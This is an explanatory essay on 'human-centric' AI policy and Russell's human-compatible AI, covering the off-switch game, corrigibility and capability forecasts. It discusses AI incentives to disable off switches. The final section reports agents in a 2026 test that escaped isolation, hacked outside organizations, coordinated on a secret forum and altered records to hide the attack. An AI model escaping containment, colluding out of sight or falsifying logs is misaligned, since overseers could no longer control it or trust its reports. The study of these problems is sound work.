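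The guidelines were voluntary. The group hoped companies would follow them because people would buy AI they trusted, and its draft described ethics as a way to develop "a unique brand of AI." On the day the final guidelines appeared, the European Commission welcomed them in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication to the EU's other institutions. The communication also announced plans to promote the approach abroad with partners such as Japan.

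### What happened to the long-term risks

The draft had a section on "potential longer-term concerns," with three examples: conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group conceded that current AI could do only narrow tasks and that these scenarios might be very unlikely. But because the harm could be very great, it recommended investing in research to reduce the uncertainty. In a footnote, it warned that self-improving AI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, a concern it shared with AI risk researchers.

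In a note at the head of the section, the group said the section had been highly controversial among its members and asked the public for comments. More than 500 people responded to the draft as a whole. Smuha calls artificial general intelligence the "most blatant example" of a topic on which their comments conflicted, and says the group was divided in the same way.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the group's 52 members, belonged to the alignment community. He co-founded Skype and funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. He had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and two of its researchers advised the group.

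Those two researchers, Avin and Belfield, asked the group in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* to keep robustness and safety as separate requirements. They also suggested protecting whistleblowers, monitoring the hardware and data that go into AI, and using methods from computer security such as "red teaming," in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They did not use the consultation to defend the disputed section, perhaps because they thought practical measures had a better chance than a warning about superintelligence. The final guidelines still merged robustness and safety into one requirement.

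The final guidelines include a short paragraph that recommends keeping long-term concerns in view and assessing them regularly. The examples moved to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that only the footnote remained from the original section, which slightly exaggerates the cut because the short paragraph also remained. It also reports that Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in, but it does not quote either of them.

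This is only one account of the threats, but it fits Smuha's description of a group that could not agree. If it is accurate, the strongest opposition to the section came from academics who worked on AI ethics, not from the companies. The section also combined worries that different people held. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, had long been concerned that conscious machines might suffer. That is a separate problem from a machine that escapes control, but someone who found the first far-fetched could easily dismiss the second too.

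Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, but none of it was included. Writing about them in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he quotes Metzinger's complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed.

### The red lines

Metzinger's better-known complaint was about AI that already existed. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines," uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including autonomous weapons, scoring citizens by their behavior, automatically identifying people by face recognition, and AI that conceals what it is.

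According to Metzinger, industry representatives then had the phrase "red lines" and the word "non-negotiable" removed. The December 2018 draft already discussed these uses under the milder heading "critical concerns," and it was written without agreement on how serious the concerns were. Metzinger (2019) said at a European Parliament event in March that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

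Klöver and Fanta counted 26 representatives of companies and their lobby associations among the 52 members, compared with four ethics experts and ten consumer protection and civil rights organizations. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organization BEUC, who was also in the group, supported Metzinger's account. She said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association for technology companies, had helped get the term removed. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment.

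In an op-ed that April, reprinted in part in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger accused industry of "ethics washing," or using ethics debates to delay regulation. He also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense," because only people can be trustworthy. Yet he considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. Access Now, a digital rights organization, urged the Commission to set red lines itself.

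Smuha's paper comes closest to a reply, though she does not write it as one. She argues that practical guidance needed engineers and companies as well as philosophers, because someone had to explain what a developer should do to protect "human autonomy." She presents the voluntary guidelines as an addition to the law.

That is a reasonable defense of having companies in the group, but it doesn't explain why they should hold half the seats. It also weakens the case for red lines in this document, because a company could have ignored a voluntary ban as easily as a voluntary recommendation. The phrase "red lines" would mainly have helped later, by giving lawmakers something to cite. In its second report, in June 2019, the group recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of people.

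The Commission was slow to take this up. In February 2020 it published a white paper on how to regulate AI. Two months later, in the Tagesspiegel Background article *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

### From the OECD to the G20

The OECD set up an expert group on AI in September 2018, and its member governments adopted the resulting principles on May 22, 2019. The second of the five principles, "Human-centred values and fairness," calls on everyone who develops or operates AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and to adopt safeguards such as "capacity for human determination." "Human-centred" here describes the values of a liberal democracy, and the principle does not require developers to observe people using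 their systems.

The wording passed between these groups while they were still drafting. *Comparison of AI guidelines*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates Japan's draft to December 27, 2018, nine days after the EU's, and the final Japanese text cites the EU draft. The ministry also reports that Japan presented its principles to the OECD's experts. The OECD's web entry for the Japanese document, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, now lists it under the OECD's own heading, "Human-centred values and fairness."

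In June 2019, under Japan's chairmanship, the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba and committed themselves to a "human-centered approach" to AI. They attached principles that they described as non-binding and had taken almost word for word from the OECD's. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so their governments had now endorsed a text under which AI developers should respect democratic values. Endorsing it carried little risk for them, since nobody would check compliance.

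### The AI Act proposal and UNESCO

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act was the first of these documents meant to become law. The Commission wrote in its introductory memorandum that rules for AI should be "human centric" so that people could trust the technology. The articles themselves relied on specific duties and bans.

Several of Metzinger's red lines reappeared in those articles, two years after industry had kept the phrase "red lines" out of the guidelines. The Commission proposed to prohibit social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. The proposed law did not cover military AI, so it did not ban autonomous weapons.

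The proposal had no equivalent of the section on long-term concerns. It regulated AI according to its intended use, with the strictest duties for uses such as hiring or credit scoring. This approach suits a program that ranks job applicants better than a general chatbot, which has no single intended use.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence followed in November 2021. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft, governments negotiated the text, and 193 member states adopted it. It is not binding either. "Human-centred" is not among its named values or principles, which include human rights, dignity, diversity and a flourishing environment. Under the Recommendation, people may choose to let AI make decisions in limited contexts, but they remain responsible and, as a rule, should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The Recommendation also rejects the use of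 AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

UNESCO discussed the long term, but it was concerned with how AI might change people's understanding of themselves, their autonomy and their dignity. It did not address AI risk researchers' problem of how to keep a very capable system under control.

### Oversight and systemic risk in the final AI Act

The European Parliament and the EU's governments gave "human-centric" a more prominent place in the AI Act when they amended the proposal before adopting it in 2024. Article 1 now lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. The introductory recitals describe AI as a tool for people and recall the expert group's seven requirements. But the Act does not define the term, and no authority can fine a company simply because its AI is not human-centric.

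Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, comes nearest to the concerns of HCI researchers. The people in charge of such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The developer must also help them stay aware of "automation bias," the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements are sound, but they may not be enough, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions that they were free to reject.

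The OECD also revised its principles in 2024. It removed "human-centred values" from the heading of the second principle but kept the phrase in the text. It replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight," the name of the first requirement in the EU guidelines. Under another principle, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

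The largest change to the AI Act came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk," whose capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

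The recitals' examples of systemic risk include failures of control related to "alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. In 2018 the expert group had put a similar worry in a footnote to its draft, among things that seemed to belong to the very distant future. Avin and Belfield's suggestions also have counterparts in the law, since developers must now attack their own models and the threshold is based on computing power. The resemblance doesn't prove their submission had any influence, because many others made similar proposals in the years between.

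The Act covers human oversight and systemic risk in separate chapters, much as the two research communities divide the subject. Article 14 concerns people who supervise a particular use of AI, such as a recruiter who reads a program's ranking of applicants. The rules on systemic risk concern the model itself, whoever uses it. A company could comply with both without asking whether the recruiter would notice if the model behind the program misled her.

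### Did policymakers take the term from researchers?

The dates suggest that Li, Stanford HAI and Shneiderman mostly did not bring "human-centric" AI into international policy. Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, was promoting "collaborative, human centric AI" in 2015, and Society 5.0 dates from 2016, both before Li's essay of March 2018. Stanford HAI later worked on policy, but it opened in March 2019, after the EU and Japan had published their drafts. Shneiderman's framework came a year after that.

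The EU's experts based the term "human-centric" on the "primacy of the human being," a principle from a 1997 European convention on medicine and human rights. Japan's council cited a 2016 Stanford report on AI's future, but only for a definition of AI, and the report came from a different program.

Design research had some influence on the EU text. The draft turns values into requirements using a method by Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher whose work is closely related to value sensitive design. In the final version, the group also recommended that designers divide work between people and AI according to "human-centric design principles" and try to augment people's skills, an aim similar to Engelbart's.

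AI risk researchers had a similar but smaller influence. The EU draft took its ethical principles from the AI4People project, which had compared six earlier sets. One set, the Asilomar AI Principles, came out of a 2017 conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded.

Policymakers therefore seem to have arrived at "human-centric AI" largely by themselves, through human rights law in Europe and industrial policy in Japan. Li's essay may have helped make the phrase fashionable, and policymakers and HCI researchers could both have picked it up from "human-centered design," a term that engineers had used for decades and that had an international standard by 1999. When HCI researchers call a system human-centered, they usually mean that someone has studied the people who use it, but none of the principles adopted in 2019 required such study.

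## How does "human-compatible" AI differ from "human-centered" AI?

"Human-compatible" AI is Stuart Russell's term for machines that pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Shneiderman are both concerned about losing control, and Shneiderman expects human-centered AI to "reduce the prospects for out-of-control technologies." They mainly disagree about where to put the safeguard. Russell wants the machine itself to have a reason to accept correction, while Shneiderman relies on interfaces and institutions that keep people in charge.

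### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in August 2016. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, provided $5,555,550 over five years (CHAI, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes the center's main subject as value alignment, or getting machines to understand what a person really wants. Russell said that having designers specify the values themselves "would probably be a disaster" (quoted in Popular Science, *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*).

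Stuart Russell presented his argument to a wider public in *Human Compatible* (2019). In the book, as TIME recounts, he imagines a superior alien civilization that e-mails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply.

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model." People give a machine an objective, and the machine pursues it as well as it can. In a 2020 talk reported in ITU's *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?*, he argued that people cannot specify objectives perfectly. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

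In 1960, the year of Licklider's essay, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. A more capable machine would pursue a wrong purpose more effectively. It would also have a reason to stop people from interrupting it, since, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Any objective that the machine cannot achieve while it is off would give it this reason, even if it has no survival instinct.

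Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates the book's alternative, three principles meant for developers:

1. A machine should have no aim except to satisfy people's preferences as fully as it can.
2. It should start out unsure what people prefer.
3. It should learn this, in the end, from people's behavior.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, including the distant future, and "behavior" covers any choice the person makes. The machine learns these preferences but does not adopt them as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

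### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, including Russell, had expressed these ideas mathematically three years before the book. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Researchers now usually call it an assistance game, partly because "cooperative" has another meaning in game theory, as *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains.

The game has two players, a human and a robot, who both see the state of the world and each other's actions. After each step they receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the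 current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, so the players don't have to keep track of the game's history. This makes the game much easier to solve, though still hard.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Suppose she can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she were alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that concluded from this that she wanted only staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up only 0.02, and the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

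This works only if the robot understands that the person is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should conclude from one action depends on the person's whole strategy. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking one up would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe. A real cook might wait for a reason unrelated to teaching, such as needing the water to boil.

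### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same approach to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If she always judges correctly, the options are worth:

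act = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

switch off = 0

defer = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The researchers proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who judges perfectly, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would do good or harm. Her decision is valuable because it carries information about what she wants, which lightning hitting the switch would not.

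Horvitz's 1999 rule for LookOut also made the program ask when it was unsure what the user wanted. The off-switch game adds the possibility that the machine could prevent the user from switching it off.

People make mistakes, however. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then:

defer = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

Once e exceeds one third, deferring is worth less than 4 and the robot does better by acting without asking. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

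Human error does less to weaken the case for deferring in their own model, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more errors. With β = 10, she would block the good action about 27% of the time and allow the bad one about 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

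Blocking a good action gives the robot a reason to bypass her, but allowing a bad one doesn't, because the robot would have done the same harm by acting alone. If she approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 4, the same as acting. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch no longer protects anyone. A physician who signs every AI-written discharge letter unread is in this position, and so, to a lesser degree, were the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

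Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. For example, a program that asked the physician about every sentence of the letter would save her no time.

### Comparing Russell and Shneiderman

There seems to be no published debate between Russell and Shneiderman. They came closest through Digital Humanism, a program based in Vienna. Shneiderman lectured for it in October 2021, and Russell wrote a chapter for its book. In the chapter, Russell proposes "to do more" than "shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs." He argues that people may not be able to put their values into words, so machines must be able to respond to unstated values. The passage describes what he would add to human-centered design, though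 he was not answering Shneiderman.

Human-centered and human-compatible AI differ first on who specifies the goal. Shneiderman leaves this to the user and wants interfaces that let people "form, express, and revise intent." In one of his examples, a resident checks the room temperature on a thermostat, chooses a new one and hears the heating come on. A thermostat built on Russell's principles would treat her choice as evidence of what she wants, perhaps comfort at a reasonable cost. If she went away for a week and left the heating on, it would be right to ask whether to turn the heating down, because she might have left a cat at home.

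Under Russell's approach, a designer still has to choose which preferences the machine treats as possible and how it interprets behavior. A mistake in those choices is harder for the resident to see than a wrong number on a dial.

Russell fears a machine that harms people by doing exactly what its objective requires and resists correction, while Shneiderman fears a system that its users cannot understand, predict or control. Shneiderman also counts too much human control as a failure.

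Even if a machine always guessed correctly what its user wanted, Shneiderman could object that the user had lost the chance to master the work and take responsibility for it. Russell could reply that the user's preferences include mastery, so the machine would, for example, let someone who wanted to learn the piano play it themselves. This reply works well for mastery but less well for responsibility, because a physician is responsible for a discharge letter whether or not she wants to be.

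Both approaches accept some machine autonomy. Shneiderman allows it where a machine must act too fast for people to intervene, as an airbag does, or where engineers understand the task well. He expects more tasks to qualify as conditions become standardized, as they did for elevators. Under his approach, people decide in advance when to allow autonomy for a whole class of situations, whereas in the off-switch game the machine decides case by case, weighing its own uncertainty against the person's errors.

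As a result, Russell's machine may overrule people in situations where Shneiderman's would not. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. The paper also found that the robot does worse when its model of what people care about is wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. Shneiderman also allows machines to overrule people, as with the breath-test lock for drunk drivers, but the lock follows a rule that anyone can inspect, while a driver could hardly check a machine's estimate of how often she is wrong.

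The two men also look for different evidence. Russell wants machines that are "provably beneficial," and much of the research on assistance games consists of proofs and simulations. Shneiderman relies on user studies, near misses and accident investigations. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) finds that his book echoes points people in its field have made for 40 years, starting in aviation psychology.

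A proof can apply to a machine that nobody has built yet, which is useful if the first serious accident could leave no chance to correct the mistake. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and it can't establish how often a tired physician makes mistakes. The simulations were also small for years. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible settings for the human's preferences, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own game, about building in Minecraft, has roughly 10^400 possible goals, and the researchers also tested their assistant with human players, as an HCI team would.

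### Can a machine's uncertainty keep it safe?

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to people only while it has something to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early center of AI risk research, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the robot in the example observes people until it is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot should stop deferring to anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time, which probably includes most people.

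Defenders of the approach can reply that a machine no longer needs an off switch once it has correctly learned what people want, but a machine that is confident and wrong is dangerous. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that she is biased against admitting her true preference.

A programmer could accidentally remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in the machine's model of human preferences had this effect. A machine can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is unsure of humanity's favorite color but intends to fill the universe with paperclips in that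 color.

Russell wants the machine to give every possible preference some probability so that it never rules out the right one. But no computer can work through every possible preference, so developers have to use a shorter list, which may leave out the right one. Carey thought researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also departs from Russell's approach by making deference a separate goal that takes priority over the task.

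Even a correct model may not be enough to make an AI accept shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a human and an AI have different information, the AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown although the human is rational and both want the same outcome. For instance, an AI that has seen a new test result may expect a physician who hasn't seen it to block a good treatment. Some obvious remedies can make the problem worse.

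A separate problem with the third principle is that behavior is ambiguous. A physician who signs a letter without reading it may not care about accuracy, or she may care a great deal but be exhausted. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behavior fits many combinations of goals and errors, and that choosing the simplest combination does not reliably identify the right one. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about how people go wrong. Psychologists and HCI researchers can help because they know a good deal about when people are tired, distracted or too trusting. They can also ask people what they meant, although the answers are also behavior and have to be interpreted too.

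Preferences also change, sometimes because of the machine. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended wishes people express to a language model, even for a task as simple as buying ingredients for a cake. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round but fixes the sequence before the game starts, so its guarantees do not cover an assistant whose suggestions change what its user wants. It also proves fundamental limits on learning to help when preferences can adapt during the game.

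The basic game also has only one human, but a discharge letter serves a physician, a patient and a hospital, who may want different things. Value sensitive design at least begins by identifying these parties.

### Can interfaces and institutions control a capable machine?

The main objection to Shneiderman is that human control does not scale. People cannot supervise work they cannot judge, and a few people cannot closely watch thousands of fast machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used the off-switch game to show that a robot certain of its objective has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the person never makes mistakes. A stop button or an audit trail works only if the machine does not interfere with it, and Shneiderman's examples, such as cameras and elevators, are machines that cannot interfere with their controls.

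Shneiderman can reply that his approach doesn't rely on the user alone to prevent harm. An interlock keeps the door of a self-cleaning oven shut above 600°F, even if the cook wants to open it. Regulators can keep an unsafe product off the market. Neither safeguard requires the machine to have an accurate model of people, so both are useful if Russell's approach fails. But both require someone to foresee the danger, and the interlock works only if the machine can't disable it.

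The two approaches are largely compatible here. A machine that defers has to show people what it plans to do, which is a problem of interface design. In the example with +10 and −20, an interface that cut the person's error rate from 30% to 10% would raise the value of deferring from 4.4 to 6.8. Better design would therefore strengthen the machine's incentive to defer as well as improve the person's decisions. An outside auditor could also test whether a machine that is supposed to be uncertain actually defers.

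Russell has also come to rely on institutions. In July 2023 he testified at a US Senate hearing on AI regulation. In his written statement, published in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he asked how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us." At a later AI summit in New Delhi, he called on governments to stop what he called an arms race among technology companies, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

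Shneiderman also wants governments to regulate AI, but he does not share Russell's reason. Shneiderman (2021) urges people to reject the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence in any meaningful sense.

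## Did the two communities disagree about how capable AI would become?

The two communities did disagree about this, but less than Shneiderman's dismissal of superhuman machines and Russell's warnings about them suggest. Few researchers on either side expected such machines soon. The communities also disagreed about whether a machine could pursue its objective in ways its makers never intended, and people who agree about capability can still disagree about that.

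### What each side expected

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered machines that greatly exceed people in virtually every field. He argued that a machine might cooperate while it was weak and resist once it was strong, so its good behavior in tests would prove little. The median expert in his surveys gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, but Bostrom thought the experts put too little probability on later dates.

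Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a report every five years. Eric Horvitz, who wrote the principles for mixed-initiative systems, proposed the project after a 2008–2009 panel on AI's long-term future raised questions too large for a single study, according to AI100. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote the first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. In the summary, which Wladawsky-Berger (2016) quotes, they found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and they thought nobody was likely to in the near future.

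Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel, said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data." He considered collaboration between people and AI a key area for research. Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but rejected the implication that there was "no long-term risk." The two men disagreed little about the next decade or so, and Russell objected to what the panel had left out. MIT Technology Review printed both men's comments that September in an article that gotcha! has since reposted as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*.

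Russell expected machines to go beyond the human level. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he told Ford that a general AI able to read better than a kindergartner would "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done."

Other alignment researchers made no such prediction. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed accidents with AI that people might build fairly soon, and thought that extreme scenarios only made the discussion more speculative. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess shuts off its own vision. They also asked how to supervise a robot when people have time to check only a few of its actions. A reader could take these problems seriously without believing in superintelligence.

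On the HCI side, Jonathan Grudin and Richard Jacques examined chatbots in "Chatbots, Humbots, and the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence" (2019). Developers had built hundreds of thousands of them since 2016 and found ambitious ones harder to get right than they had expected. Some developers had people take over the difficult questions. A machine that could discuss anything seemed far away when programs could not deal with one company's customers. That was a reasonable inference from the chatbots of the time, but ChatGPT appeared three years later.

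Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation, told ActuIA (2021) that the first AI100 report had dealt only briefly with risks and that the second, published in September 2021, showed much greater concern. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils* summarizes the second report as a call for attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse, so the new concern was mainly about people.

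Fei-Fei Li took a similar position after ChatGPT's release. In a 2023 interview presented in Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, she said she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now." According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she also told an interviewer that the debate about existential threats was intellectually "a worthy discussion to have," but that other dangers worried her much more.

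Her reason, given in the 2024 interview *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* in Issues in Science and Technology, was that AI is a tool and "tools don't have independent values." When she felt pessimistic, it was because of people, including their irresponsibility and the unfair role of money and power. She still expected AI to be capable enough to help cure diseases and find new materials. When the interviewer asked what might always remain beyond it, she named compassion and love.

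### How capability becomes danger

If the two communities had disagreed mainly about capability, each would have been right about the kind of AI it expected. A good interface is enough while users can recognize a bad result, but not once the AI is so much better at the work that they can no longer check it. HCI researchers mostly studied AI whose results users could check. A later review found that in most studies of human-AI collaboration, researchers assumed the AI was less capable than people.

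The first half of this argument is too optimistic, since wrong suggestions misled radiologists who could read most mammograms correctly on their own. The second half leaves out a step, as a little arithmetic with invented numbers shows:

letters that go out wrong = share of drafts with an error × share of those errors the physician misses

Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 20% of its discharge letters and the physician catches nine out of ten of those errors. Then 2% of the letters go out wrong. The next version makes errors in only 5% of letters, but they are subtler and the physician catches one in five, so 4% go out wrong, twice as many as with the less accurate version. If a third version makes errors in 1% of letters, no more than 1% can go out wrong, even if the physician signs them all unread.

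Surpassing its user therefore doesn't by itself make an AI dangerous, but the AI becomes dangerous if its remaining errors are much more serious or no longer accidental. AI risk researchers expect both. Training an AI on people's approval favors the errors that people miss, and the machine Bostrom describes hides its intentions until it can act on them.

Li and the 2016 panel rejected this further step. The panel had written about goals and intentions, and Li about values. Someone who thought of AI as a tool could expect it to outperform doctors at everything and still find Bostrom's fear groundless.

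### What the measurements show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported in May that its length was at least 16 hours. An increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

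METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length, so someone still has to check its work. Checking may be easy, because a program that takes two days to write can take minutes to test. The horizon therefore doesn't show when people will no longer be able to check the work, but it does show that the chatbots of 2019 were a poor guide to what followed.

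AI also doesn't overtake people at every task at the same time. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index found that one of Google's models had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while a leading model could read an analog clock only 50.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected* reports that AI agents' success rate on ordinary computer tasks rose from 12% to about 66%. A physician who can't follow an AI assistant's statistics may still notice immediately that it has confused two patients.

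Some forecasters expect much slower progress from here. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed by 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. This definition is demanding, and the institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

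The third AI100 report, published in November 2026, also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. The panel thinks that adding data and computing power, the method behind most recent progress, is reaching its limits. Training a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021 and nearly $500 million in 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

Earlier announcements of a slowdown were premature. GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent general intelligence had effectively been proven wrong. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes this remark in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of his article for MIT Technology Review. Within a year, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was more than four times its figure for GPT-5.

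### The agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, without the usual safeguards. Some of them exploited a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said that they were after secret information they could use in the test, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*

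METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had set up a secret forum and posted more than 70,000 messages there. Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack and a few altered the records to hide it. Other companies then checked their own tests. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four organizations, and Meta disclosed one case.

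The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says these events refute everyone who had dismissed the danger. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Amodei, who was lead author on "Concrete Problems" and now heads Anthropic, warned that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months if capabilities kept accelerating without enough safeguards. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) blames flaws in oversight and engineering, and says companies can reduce them with ordinary security measures such as better isolation and constant monitoring.

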